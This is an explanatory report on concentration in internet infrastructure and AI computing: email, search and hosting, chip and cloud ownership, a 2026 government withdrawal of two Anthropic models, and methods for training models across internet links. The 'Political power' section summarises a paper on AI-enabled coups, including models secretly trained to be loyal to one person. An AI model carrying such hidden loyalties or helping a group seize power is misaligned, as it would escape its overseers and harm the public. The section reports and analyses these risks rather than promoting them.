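From 1997, server operators could consult shared blocklists of internet addresses that had sent spam. *Agentic AI* (2026) recounts in its history of spam filtering that some lists covered whole ranges of addresses and shut out entire providers or regions. A newcomer could also rent an address and inherit its previous user's bad reputation. Filters that learned from examples later caught large volumes of changing spam better than lists did. The providers with the most mail had the most examples, so a small operator could not build a filter as good as theirs. By the early 2010s, Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo handled so much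 email that their filters in effect set the standard for whether anyone's mail would arrive.

Running a mail server also became more complicated. *Not that Simple* (Holzbauer, Ullrich and colleagues, 2022) found that the number of technical documents about email and its security had grown from fewer than 100 to nearly 500 in two decades. DMARC, one of the newer standards, lets a domain's owner tell receivers what to do with messages that fail an identity check. Anyone may implement it, but adoption jumped when Google and Yahoo began requiring it of bulk senders in 2024. Fewer than half of published DMARC records request that all failing mail be quarantined or rejected, so many owners apparently did just enough to satisfy the two companies. The IETF writes email's standards, but a large receiver can decide which ones senders have to follow.

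Sean Kamath, who runs two small mail servers for family, commented under Berezin's article that Google usually marks their messages as spam and that Hotmail claims the servers are on a blocklist. Larger organisations with their own technicians have also given up running their own email. Several Dutch universities moved to Microsoft's email between late 2018 and early 2020, and *Heads in the Clouds* (2021) found that their stated reasons included a common platform and better security. A university that outsources its email may well get a better service, but it gives up a function that it used to control.

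### Search and social platforms

The two students in a16z crypto's example, who could index the web without asking CompuServe, founded Google. Anyone may still index the web without permission, but few people would see the result. In August 2024, US judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally monopolised search, partly through $26 billion in payments to be the default search engine on phones and browsers (Bloomberg Government's *Google Loses US Antitrust Suit On Search Deals for Defaults* (2024)). The ruling put Google's share of general searches at 89.2% overall and 94.9% on mobile devices, according to iClarified's *Judge Rules Google Illegally Monopolized Search Market* (2024).

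People disagree about how much of this is due to defaults. Mehta pointed out that Bing has 80% of searches on Microsoft's Edge browser, where it is the default (SiliconANGLE, 2024). A critic of the ruling replied that Google has 80% of searches on Windows computers, even though they come with Edge and Bing, so people must go out of their way to use Google (Reason's *Federal Court Rules That Google Illegally Maintained a Monopoly*). Both figures can be true, because many Windows users choose to install Google's Chrome browser and get Google as the default search engine with it. Mehta accepted that Google was widely regarded as the best search engine in the United States, so quality must explain part of its share.

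His remedy let Google keep sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others. Antitrust enforcers asked an appeals court in July 2026 to reverse that decision, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026).

Social platforms grew through network effects, which make a service more useful as more people join. If nineteen of a person's twenty friends use one service, a better rival can connect that person with only one of them. Facebook reported more than three billion monthly users at the end of 2023. The baker can switch email companies by changing a public record and keep receiving mail, but Facebook's users can't switch companies this way and keep receiving their friends' posts. Nottingham adds that the large sites secured legal bans on connecting to their services without permission, which made leaving harder.

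The Fediverse is one open alternative, a group of social networks that exchange posts through a shared protocol. Anyone can set up a server for it. *An evidence-based and critical analysis of the Fediverse decentralization promises* (2024) compares the Fediverse's structure to email's and treats email's concentration as a warning.

### Hosting and the domain name system

A website's owner can host it on any computer with an internet connection, but renting server space is usually cheaper and more reliable. Content delivery networks, which keep copies of a site in many cities so that pages load quickly, have even stronger economies of scale. Nottingham notes that they can serve a site for a fraction of what its owner would otherwise pay.

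Customers may not notice how much a host decides for them. *Hosting Industry Centralization and Consolidation* (2021) found that 17 million domains moved from one large host to Google's cloud between 2020 and 2021, and attributes such shifts to single policy decisions. The domains' owners are unlikely to have all chosen Google independently. (The paper calls the first host Cloudflare, but the network number it gives belongs to GoDaddy.)

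The domain name system has always been centralised around a single root list, because if two companies could own the same name, a browser wouldn't know which one to contact. ICANN, a nonprofit organisation, has coordinated the list since 1998, with representatives of governments, network operators and users. Some people consider ICANN illegitimate and would rather use a blockchain. Nottingham considers a single source of names technically necessary and sees its governance as a way to limit the risk of centralisation, but he warns that such a body can come under the control of the interests it governs.

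Nothing requires the local servers that look up names to be few, yet a small number of cloud companies now handle a disproportionate share of lookups, according to research summarised in *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (2026). Users can choose another server, but most have little reason to think about it.

### What a standard can prevent

Nottingham published his analysis in 2023 as RFC 9518, which is his own view and not a standard, although the same series contains the internet's standards. He calls a function centralised when only one entity or a small group can observe, capture or control it, or extract rent from it. He distinguishes this from technical centralisation, where a single machine or cable can bring a service down, and political centralisation, where a country can control a function across the whole internet. Engineers can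 fix technical centralisation by adding more machines, but a cloud company with many data centres may have done this and still hold all the control.

He mainly argues that open standards may be necessary to avoid centralisation but are not sufficient, because adoption is voluntary and much of what drives concentration is economic or legal. The chat protocol XMPP was designed to let people on different services talk to one another, as with email, but many of the largest operators used it without connecting to other services. Somebody can build a closed service on top of almost any internet protocol, including TCP/IP.

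Nottingham accepts some centralisation, because specialists often run risky functions such as card payments better than amateurs would, and a central body may be easier for the public to oversee. He worries most when nobody holds the central party to account and users can't replace it. He therefore recommends that standards bodies make switching providers easy and write standards for functions that companies now keep proprietary. Legislators can then require large companies to use those standards, which standards bodies can't do themselves.

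### Exit and entry

The best defence of open protocols is that they kept the large providers replaceable. A business that owns its domain can leave Google by editing its MX record, and it keeps the same email addresses. Domains in Liu and colleagues' sample changed providers throughout the four years. MX records also let new kinds of company enter the market. ProofPoint and Mimecast sell security filtering. A customer points its MX record at one of them, and that company removes dangerous messages and passes on the rest. Neither needed permission from the company that ran the customer's mailboxes, and by 2021 both were among the five companies that most often received mail for popular domains.

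This is a substantial achievement, and Facebook has nothing comparable. It is worth less to someone whose address ends in "gmail.com", because Google owns that name. Those who leave Google or Microsoft often move to the other. Most of the US government domains that left Google between late 2019 and mid-2021 apparently went to Microsoft. Anyone who leaves both still needs Google's and Microsoft's filters to accept their mail.

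The internet precedent therefore supports a narrower claim about AI than "open systems win." The internet's protocols let almost anyone build at the layer above without asking permission, and many people did, but this openness did not spread ownership at that layer. Google, for example, needed nobody's permission to start, but the openness that helped it gave its users no share in the company and no vote on its rules. Small suppliers that survived, such as email hosts for small businesses, could enter the market cheaply, and customers could leave a larger rival without losing their domain names. Dial-up ISPs had only the advantage of cheap entry, and they lost it when broadband arrived.

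## Who controls AI computing power and services now, and what are the risks?

In 1996, a computer shop could become an internet provider with a bank of modems and a few hundred customers, but nobody can enter large-scale AI computing that cheaply. Five American companies own most of the world's AI chips, and two of the leading model makers, OpenAI and Anthropic, rent most of the computing power they use. In June 2026, the US government made two of the most capable models unavailable worldwide by sending a letter to one of these companies.

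### Chips and their owners

Nvidia designs most of the world's AI processors. Google and Amazon design their own, AMD sells an alternative, and Huawei supplies the Chinese market. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of the leading designs, including Nvidia's, Google's and AMD's, so a newcomer with a better chip design would still need a place in TSMC's production schedule. TSMC depends on the Dutch company ASML, the only supplier of the machines that print the finest circuits.

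Epoch AI, a research group, estimates how many AI chips exist and who owns them. Because chips differ in speed, it counts them in equivalents of the H100, an older Nvidia processor, so a chip that performs 2.3 times as many operations a second counts as 2.3 H100s. According to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, the world total had passed 15 million by January 2026, and the hardware needed over 10 gigawatts of power, roughly twice what New York City consumes.

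Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of this compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The estimate covers chips made for data centres but not the graphics cards in people's homes, which many open networks hope to use.

Since all five companies are American, the US share by nationality of owner is at least 71%. The chips' physical location is less clear, because Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* does not track it and American companies often build data centres abroad. The database has a category for Chinese owners but leaves out smuggled chips. Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* uses Epoch AI's separate list of notable models, in which the United States and China account for nearly all the computation used to train frontier models.

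Companies also don't always use the chips they own. OpenAI rents chips mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google, but Epoch AI counts those chips as the cloud companies'. Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, can't use all of the company's chips, because many of them serve cloud customers, search and advertising. In another analysis, Epoch AI concludes that most AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier AI. The 71% is therefore a better measure of who can grant or refuse access to chips than of who is training the strongest models.

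### How concentrated is that?

Competition authorities often measure market concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of all the firms' percentage shares. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, and a hundred equal firms score 100. US agencies consider a market moderately concentrated if it scores between 1,000 and 1,800 and highly concentrated if it scores above that.

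The five largest owners of AI compute hold 71% of the world's total, and Google alone holds about a quarter, according to Network World's *Google owns the most AI compute, and it built it its way* (2026). The other four therefore hold about 46%. These figures are enough to work out a minimum level of concentration, measured as the sum of the owners' squared shares. That sum is lowest if the four have equal shares and the remaining 29% is split among a great many tiny owners.

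| Owner | Assumed share | Contribution to the index |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 25% | 25² = 625 |
| Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle | 11.5% each | 4 × 11.5² = 529 |
| Everyone else | 29% in tiny holdings | about 0 |
| Total | 100% | about 1,154 |

The real figure must be higher, since the four companies' shares are not equal. If Microsoft owned as much as Google and the other three shared the remaining 21% equally, the figure for all five would be almost 1,400. Ownership of AI compute is at least moderately concentrated, but probably below the American threshold for high concentration.

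Cloud services and chip design score higher on the concentration index than ownership of AI compute does. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority found in July 2025 that Amazon and Microsoft each had 30–40% of British spending on cloud infrastructure, and Google 5–10%. Even the low ends of those ranges give 30² + 30² + 5² = 1,825, though the figures cover all cloud computing, not only AI. In chip design, Nvidia's share of more than half contributes over 2,500 alone. The index for compute also treats the five largest owners as separate rivals, although they all buy from Nvidia, and it includes Meta's chips, although Meta has no cloud business through which to rent them out.

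### Model makers and their clouds

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have a clear lead among American developers, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI are also developing frontier models. Customers have choices beyond the leaders. On OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many different models, Chinese open-weight models accounted for less than 2% of traffic in late 2024 and about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026, Lawfare reports. But OpenRouter is designed to make switching easy, so its users are probably more willing to change models than most customers.

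When Anthropic applied to sell shares to the public in October 2026, its prospectus showed how much a leading AI developer depends on cloud companies. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company had committed at least $475 billion to future cloud computing, much of it payable regardless of how much it uses. In the first half of the year, it had revenue of $16.28 billion and spent $2.4 billion on serving customers and $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that an amended version set out minimum payments of $121.3 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft, though Anthropic pays only as the capacity is delivered.

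All three suppliers also invest in Anthropic, Fortune (2026) reports, and all three sell its models through their own clouds. Latent Space's *Anthropic files for $2T IPO in 2 weeks* puts cloud partners' share of Anthropic's revenue at 48%. Google also competes with Anthropic through Gemini. The suppliers depend on Anthropic too, since it is a huge customer and Amazon recorded a gain of $12.3 billion in one quarter, mainly on its Anthropic shares, according to Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Anthropic can also play its suppliers off against one another, and it plans to set up its own data centres, according to Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*.

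The cloud companies' investments in Anthropic do not give them formal control. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its business partners mostly hold non-voting shares. A trust whose members have no financial interest in the company can elect a majority of the board, and the seven founders will control 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Public investors will share in earnings and get one vote per share, but they will have almost no say in governance because they can't outvote the founders.

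### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released two versions of the same model on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer and was available only to selected partners, for finding and fixing software weaknesses. A week earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order calling for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to powerful models for up to 30 days before release. The order stated that it did not authorise mandatory licensing.

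On 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive, which a US official later confirmed had come from the Commerce Department (Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026)). It barred all foreign nationals from both models, wherever they lived, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it turned both models off for everyone. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern, and that the government was recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people over a "narrow potential jailbreak", meaning a way around the safeguards.

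The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had prompted Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that when the company repeated the work with other models, less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same attack code. Anthropic was defending its own product, but Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, reached a similar view in Lawfare. He wrote that other public models had comparable abilities and that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict them. He added that the government's action looked "at best like an overreaction", and at worst like part of a campaign against Anthropic, which was already in a legal fight with the Defense Department.

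On 26 June the government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Anthropic had added a filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupted harmless programming work more often. It also promised the government expanded early access to important new models, staff to help with testing, and a "significant" amount of compute.

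OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-5.6 during the same weeks. On 25 June, Axios reported that two White House offices had asked the company to restrict the model to partners the government approved, the first such request before a release (*Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, 2026). The next day, OpenAI opened a preview to around 20 companies (Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*, 2026). The Commerce Department's testing centre examined the model further, and OpenAI announced on 7 July that it would release the model to everyone on 9 July. According to DW, OpenAI described its cooperation as voluntary but said that such a process should not become the long-term default.

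In both cases, the state exercised its power through a company. Because Anthropic controlled access to its models, officials needed only one letter and did not have to find users or reach machines in other countries. If many independent operators had held copies, the government would have had to write to all of them, including those outside its jurisdiction. Advocates of open networks see that difficulty as protection, while some regulators would rather supervise a few developers.

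### Licensing in all but name?

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress argues that these events together amount to a licensing system, though no single step created one. In his view, they let the president decide what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public may have it. OpenAI made its agreement two weeks after the government forced a competitor's models off the market, so it was hardly voluntary. A White House official rejected Conner's description and told Axios that "no such permission is required or granted".

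The administration reportedly completed the framework in early August and then declined to publish it. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, written for Lawfare that October, points out that outsiders don't know which models it covers, who may see it, or whether it stops companies from sharing models with other governments. The nonprofit Protect Democracy has sued for information about the framework (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*).

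Just Security argued that courts would quickly stop any attempt to make the framework mandatory without support in an existing law. But export control is such a law, and a government that can use it against one model can make requests about the next one that are hard to refuse. This makes Conner's description persuasive, though it rests mainly on one order and one request in a single month. A formal licence might even be preferable, because applicants would know the criteria and could appeal. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls what happened the worst version of licensing, arbitrary and after the fact.

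Conner and Anthropic both accept some such powers. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases under a transparent process set out in law. Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions with disclosure and court review.

### Losing access and paying more

Anyone who uses a model over the internet depends on the provider to keep it available. Fable 5's customers lost access to it for nearly three weeks, though they could still use Anthropic's older models and those of its competitors. Companies can also cut people off for commercial reasons. In June 2025, Anthropic withdrew most of the direct access to its Claude models from Windsurf, a maker of programming tools, after reports that OpenAI was going to buy Windsurf. Anthropic also competed with Windsurf, because it sold its own programming tool.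 Windsurf's customers had no part in the dispute, but they had to find another way to use Claude or change models.

A provider with few competitors could also raise its prices once customers had built their products around its model. There is little sign of this so far. OpenAI offered GPT-5.6 Terra, the middle version, at half the price of GPT-5.5 for similar performance, and Anthropic cut costs for some users in September, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Many of Anthropic's customers can leave with little or no notice, and the company warns investors that it may have to lower its prices. But it has begun to offer discounts to businesses that sign multi-year contracts they can't cancel.

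The risk is greater in the cloud. The British inquiry found that fewer than 1% of customers switched providers in a year, which it attributed to technical barriers and the fees providers charge for moving data out. It also found that Microsoft's software licences disadvantage rival providers. Developers who have adapted their programs to Google's or Amazon's own chips have another reason to stay, because switching hardware requires more engineering work.

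### Outages, surveillance and steering

When competing services rely on the same supplier, they can all fail at once. On 18 November 2025, an oversized configuration file crashed software at Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, and people had trouble reaching both ChatGPT and Claude. If two services are each down 1% of the time for unrelated reasons, both will be down at once about 0.01% of the time, so a customer who subscribes to both is well protected. If they share a supplier that is down 0.5% of the time, both will be down at least 0.5% of the time, or fifty times as often. Large suppliers may still be more reliable than small ones, so a customer can be right to choose them even though everyone's choices together make a simultaneous failure more likely.

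A company that runs a model for others can also read what they type. Anthropic required customers' data to be kept for 30 days with Fable 5, so that it could investigate attempts to get around the safeguards. That is a reasonable purpose, but stored conversations can also be used for other things. In 2025 an American court ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that users had deleted, because newspapers suing the company wanted them as evidence.

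The provider can also change the model's answers in ways that users may find hard to notice. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the instructions that the model received with each conversation. The change was clumsy enough for users to notice immediately, but a subtler one might have lasted longer. Some steering is disclosed, as when Fable 5 tells users that it has blocked a request and sent it to a weaker model. Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher who had recently joined Anthropic, still found the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy", according to Fortune (2026).

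### Political power

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) describes the most serious danger, which is that a person or small group could use AI to seize power. Anyone attempting this has always needed soldiers, officials and technicians, who can stop it if enough of them refuse to help. Advanced AI could remove this check by doing their work. The paper describes several ways this could happen. A head of state could replace staff with AI systems that obey only him. Someone inside a company could train a model to be secretly loyal to them, and that loyalty might persist after governments and armies had adopted the model. A small group could also keep the best systems for itself and use them to plan, persuade or attack computer networks before anyone else had comparable help.

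No such coup has happened, and the argument depends on AI that can replace a large part of a state's workforce. Concentration matters to the argument because exclusive access is possible only if few organisations have the strongest models. Conner gives a milder example. Under unpublished rules, an administration could name the Republican National Committee a "trusted partner" with early access to a new model before an election and leave out its Democratic counterpart. He does not allege that this has happened. Davidson and his co-authors recommend audits for hidden loyalties, rules against using AI for coups, and sharing powerful capabilities among several parties that can check one another, none of which requires a network that anyone can join.

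*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence research institute RUSI, observes that most people outside Silicon Valley and a small part of Washington already have little influence over decisions about access. The June order directly targeted foreign users of Fable 5, who could neither vote for the government that issued it nor expect Anthropic to defy it.

### Zuckerberg's case for openness

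In August 2026 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, published an essay, *The Future Is for Everyone*. He rejects the idea that AI is too dangerous to be safe without an "extreme concentration of power", and he argues that hoping for a benevolent absolute power has not worked in the past. He wants American open models to be the world's best, opposes restrictions on foreign open models, and defends distillation, in which one model learns from another's answers.

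Mike Masnick, editor of the technology site Techdirt, agrees with much of Mark Zuckerberg's argument for open, decentralized AI but distrusts him. In *Zuckerberg Is Right About Open, Decentralized AI* (2026), Masnick writes that Zuckerberg did more than anyone to turn an open web into closed social networks, and that Facebook sued people who tried to build on it. He thinks Zuckerberg discovered the dangers of concentrated power only when Meta fell behind in AI.

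Masnick is right to separate Zuckerberg's argument from his motives. Those motives don't make concentration any safer, but they are a reason to doubt that Meta would stay open if it took the lead. The essay's remedy is also limited. If Meta published every model it made, more people could build on them, but Meta would still be one of the four largest owners of AI compute and would still decide what to train next.

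### The case for scale

Large companies have cost advantages. If a chip costs $2 an hour to own and run, each hour of useful work costs $4 when the chip is busy half the time and $2.50 when it is busy 80% of the time. A cloud provider with many customers in different time zones can keep its chips busier than a university or a small firm. It also buys in bulk and employs specialists whom small operators couldn't afford. One argument against breaking up the industry is therefore that it would make AI more expensive for the people it was meant to help, and that competition law can punish companies that abuse their position.

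Falling prices support the first part of that argument, at least while several strong developers compete. The second part is weaker because the US government's search case against Google began in 2020 and was still before an appeals court in July 2026, and AI companies can win or lose a market in far less time. Authorities can act sooner by setting rules in advance, for example on the cost of moving data between clouds. But competition law would not have helped Fable 5's users, because Anthropic had not abused its market power. They needed legal limits on what a government can order a company to do.

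## How can computers joined by ordinary internet links train one model?

Anyone who wants to train a large model without a big cloud company has to use machines that belong to many owners and sit in different places. Training normally sends huge amounts of data between machines, and ordinary internet links are much slower than the cables inside a data centre. Researchers have found ways to cut that traffic by factors of hundreds or thousands, but most of these methods make the model slightly worse or limit who can take part.

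### Eight days for one update

The standard way to split training across computers is data parallelism. Each computer, or node, holds a full copy of the model and processes its own part of each batch of text. The nodes then average their gradients and all apply the same average, which keeps the copies identical. They must repeat this exchange after every batch, and each gradient contains one number for every weight in the model.

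Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) works out how long this would take for DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion weights, at a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits per second (Mbit/s). Each node sends and receives a 32-bit number for every weight:

2 × 671 billion × 32 bits ÷ 60 million bits per second ≈ 716,000 seconds, or about 8 days

DeepSeek trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens in batches of about 63 million. That makes about 235,000 updates, so the exchanges alone would take more than 5,000 years. Even over a faster home connection of 1,000 Mbit/s, they would take about 300 years. *Decentralized Training Looms* (Long, 2024) puts the speed of links inside a data centre at about 500,000 Mbit/s.

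### Exchanging updates less often

Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, proposed that nodes should train alone for hundreds of steps between exchanges. Their method, whose name is short for Distributed Low-Communication, repeats the same round many times:

1. Every node starts from the same shared weights and takes a fixed number of ordinary training steps on its own data.
2. It subtracts its new weights from the shared ones. The difference shows how far it has moved and in which direction.
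3. The nodes average their differences.
4. An "outer" update moves the shared weights according to that average, and every node starts the next round from the result.

Suppose a shared weight is 2, and after local training one node has 2.6 and another has 2.4. Subtracting each node's value from the shared weight gives −0.6 and −0.4, which average −0.5. Subtracting that average from the shared weight would move it to 2.5. DiLoCo's outer update also has momentum, a fading total of the averages from earlier rounds, so the weight moves further when the averages from successive rounds have the same sign.

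Douillard and his colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this on a model of 150 million weights that they had partly trained. Eight nodes exchanged updates once every 500 steps. The resulting model had a perplexity of 15.02, compared with 15.30 for ordinary data parallelism with the same data and computation. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better. Exchanging updates 500 times less often would reduce Epoch AI's 5,000 years to about ten.

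The method works less well as more nodes join. In the same experiments, 64 nodes did about as well as 16, although they used four times as much computation. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, measured this more directly by keeping the total amount of training text fixed while they varied the number of copies. They found that the loss, the error that training tries to reduce, was roughly proportional to

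N^−0.0985 × M^0.0116

where N is the number of weights and M is the number of copies. Going from one copy to eight multiplies the loss by 8^0.0116, an increase of about 2.4%. A model 1.28 times larger would make up for that. Since larger models also got proportionally more text, the computation would rise by 1.28², or about 1.6 times. Epoch AI reads the same results as a factor of 1.5. If every further eightfold increase in nodes cost another factor of 1.5, a run with 10,000 nodes would need six times the computation of a centralised one.

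That is a long extrapolation from experiments with at most eight copies. The penalty also shrank as the models grew. Compared with ordinary data parallelism, eight copies raised the loss by 3.9% in a model of 35 million weights but by only 1.1% in one of 2.4 billion. Six could therefore be too high for a very large model, or too low if new problems appear with thousands of nodes.

DiLoCo by itself would still not let people train a model like DeepSeek-V3 from home. In a simulation by Charles and colleagues, nodes that exchanged updates every 300 steps needed 1,700 Mbit/s of bandwidth to spend even half their time computing.

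### Sending less each time

The nodes can also send smaller updates by rounding each number to fewer bits (quantisation) or sending only some of the numbers (sparsification). *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues, 2025) adds both to DiLoCo's local steps in a method called SparseLoCo.

| What happens | Equation |
|---|---|
| A node measures how far it moved | Δ = θ − θ_local |
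| It adds what it left unsent earlier, then selects and rounds | s = Q(Top-k(βe + Δ)) |
| It stores the new remainder | e_new = βe + Δ − s |
| Every node applies the average of all R messages | θ_new = θ − α × (s₁ + … + s_R) ÷ R |

In these equations, θ is the shared weights and θ_local is the node's weights after its local steps. Top-k keeps only the k values largest in magnitude, and Q rounds them. The stored remainder is e, and β, usually 0.95, makes it fade slowly. The size of the outer update depends on α.

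Storing the remainder is called error feedback, and it prevents small but persistent changes from getting lost. Suppose a node can send only one of two differences each round. In the first round they are 0.9 and 0.5, so it sends 0.9 and stores 0.5. In the next round the new differences are 0.4 and 0.3. The node adds 0.95 × 0.5 to the second, which raises it to 0.775, and sends it because it is now the larger of the two.

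SparseLoCo has no separate outer momentum. When Sarfi and colleagues simply added Top-k to DiLoCo, the results were poor, and they suspect the momentum kept repeating the few large changes that got through. The stored remainder seems to do the same job as momentum. In one test, DiLoCo's loss was 2.760 with shared momentum, 2.868 with none, and 2.761 when each node kept its own momentum and regularly removed the largest entries, much as error feedback does.

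With eight nodes and an exchange every 15 steps, SparseLoCo reached a loss of 2.70 on a model of 512 million weights, sending 17 megabytes at a time. DiLoCo reached 2.76 and sent 512 megabytes. The comparison is less favourable when exchanges are rarer. These are the losses with one exchange every 50 steps:

| Method | 8 nodes | 16 nodes | 32 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data parallelism (exchange at every step) | 2.69 | 2.69 | 2.69 |
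| DiLoCo | 2.81 | 2.87 | 2.93 |
| SparseLoCo, sending 6.25% of values | 2.79 | 2.82 | 2.88 |
| SparseLoCo, sending 1.56% of values | 2.89 | 2.92 | 3.00 |

SparseLoCo also gets worse as nodes join, and it does worse than DiLoCo if it sends too little. Covenant-72B, the open training run that used SparseLoCo to train a model of 72 billion weights, sent 1.56% of the values every 30 steps. At that density, SparseLoCo did better than DiLoCo with exchanges every 15 steps but worse with exchanges every 50. Sarfi and his co-authors, some of whom work for the company behind the run, considered a matched comparison at that size too expensive.

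*Covenant-72B* describes a compression method that divides the weights into blocks of 4,096 and sends the 64 largest values from each. Each value takes 2 bits, and its position in the block takes another 12, because 2¹² is 4,096.

64 × (2 + 12) ÷ 4,096 ≈ 0.219 bits per weight

32 ÷ 0.219 ≈ 146

Each message is therefore 146 times smaller than one with a 32-bit number for every weight, or 73 times smaller than one with 16-bit numbers, which are also common. Most of the remaining data is positions. Nodes exchange messages only every 30 steps, so each node sends about 4,400 times less data than it would with 32-bit updates at every step.

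### A discrepancy in the bandwidth figures

According to *Covenant-72B*, the nodes trained for 20 minutes at a time and then exchanged updates in 70 seconds, with no node exceeding 500 "Mb/s" for downloads or 110 for uploads. These figures are hard to reconcile. At 0.219 bits per weight, an update for 72 billion weights is 15.75 gigabits. Each of 20 nodes uploads its own update to cloud storage and downloads the other 19, which total about 299 gigabits. If "Mb" means megabits, as it normally does, the upload takes 143 seconds at the maximum speed and the download takes ten minutes, both longer than the reported 70 seconds.

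Sarfi and colleagues give the same two figures as speeds that one test node never exceeded, so they were apparently measured peaks rather than imposed limits. But that doesn't explain how the data could arrive in time. The numbers roughly fit if "Mb" means megabytes, which are eight times larger than megabits. The upload would then take 18 seconds and the download 75. An earlier test with 15 nodes and a model of 8 billion weights also supports this reading. With the same compression, its downloads would take 49 seconds if the speeds were in megabits and 6 if they were in megabytes, and the reported exchange took 12. Neither paper states a connection speed in megabytes per second, so this reading remains a guess.

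The difference between megabytes and megabits affects who could take part. A download speed of 500 megabytes per second is 4,000 megabits per second, far more than most homes have. At 500 megabits per second, a node would spend about a third of its time waiting, compared with the roughly 5% the paper reports.

Each node's downloads also grow as more nodes join. With 1,000 nodes, each would have to fetch almost 16,000 gigabits per round, which would take over an hour even at 4,000 Mbit/s. A central server could average the updates first, but then everyone would depend on it.

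### Splitting the model between machines

DiLoCo and SparseLoCo normally require each participant to hold the whole model. For Covenant-72B, each participant needed at least eight Nvidia B200s, expensive data-centre chips. Pipeline parallelism avoids this requirement by giving each machine only a few of the model's layers, the successive stages of calculation between the input and the prediction.

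The training system in *Agora* splits a model of 8.6 billion weights into seven stages, with several machines holding copies of each. A coordinating program sends a piece of text to a machine in the first stage, receives its intermediate results and passes them to a machine in the second. The last stage compares the model's predictions with the real text. The program then goes back through the same machines in reverse order, and each machine computes the gradient for its own layers. A contributor needs a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory, which some consumer cards have, and 80 gigabytes of ordinary memory, much more than most home computers have.

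Machines in a pipeline exchange intermediate results much more often than DiLoCo's nodes exchange updates. For a text of 4,096 tokens, Agora's model produces 5,120 numbers per token at the end of each stage:

4,096 × 5,120 × 32 bits ≈ 671 megabits

At 200 Mbit/s, the minimum download speed for contributors, this would have taken more than three seconds. A typical contributor's machine needed less than 0.3 seconds for the calculation itself, so it would have spent most of its time waiting.

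Agora gets around this by restricting what the layers can produce. Describing a point in a room takes three numbers, but two are enough if everyone knows that it lies on a particular tabletop. Similarly, Agora confines the changing part of each token's 5,120 numbers to a fixed "subspace" with about 51 dimensions. The sender subtracts what the receiver already knows, such as the token's position in the text, and sends 51 coordinates. The receiver uses them to rebuild all 5,120 numbers exactly. This shrinks the message about 100-fold, to less than 7 megabits.

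The designers build the restriction into the weights to guarantee that nothing falls outside the subspace. Each matrix that adds to a layer's output has the form W = ZUᵀ, where U contains the 51 shared directions and training changes only Z. The compression loses no information in transit, but it limits what the model can learn. *Agora* compares its results with a centralised run that had the same restriction, so the comparison can show how much training over the internet reduced performance, but not how much the restriction did.

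Larger models should make pipelines easier to run over slow links. If each token is represented by twice as many numbers, a stage sends twice as much data but does about four times as much calculation, so it needs half as much bandwidth per calculation. Long, who works at Pluralis, the company behind Agora, made a similar argument in 2024. His main example then was SWARM, an earlier pipeline system that had trained a model of 1.3 billion weights over 200 Mbit/s links at about half the normal speed.

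Delay is harder to reduce than data volume. Each piece of text makes a round trip to every stage twice. In Agora's run, contributors with more than the minimum bandwidth did no more work than those with the minimum, but those with the longest network delays completed about 40% fewer batches than those with the shortest. Part of that gap is probably due to hardware, since the machines with short delays tended to have different cards.

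### Keeping the copies in agreement

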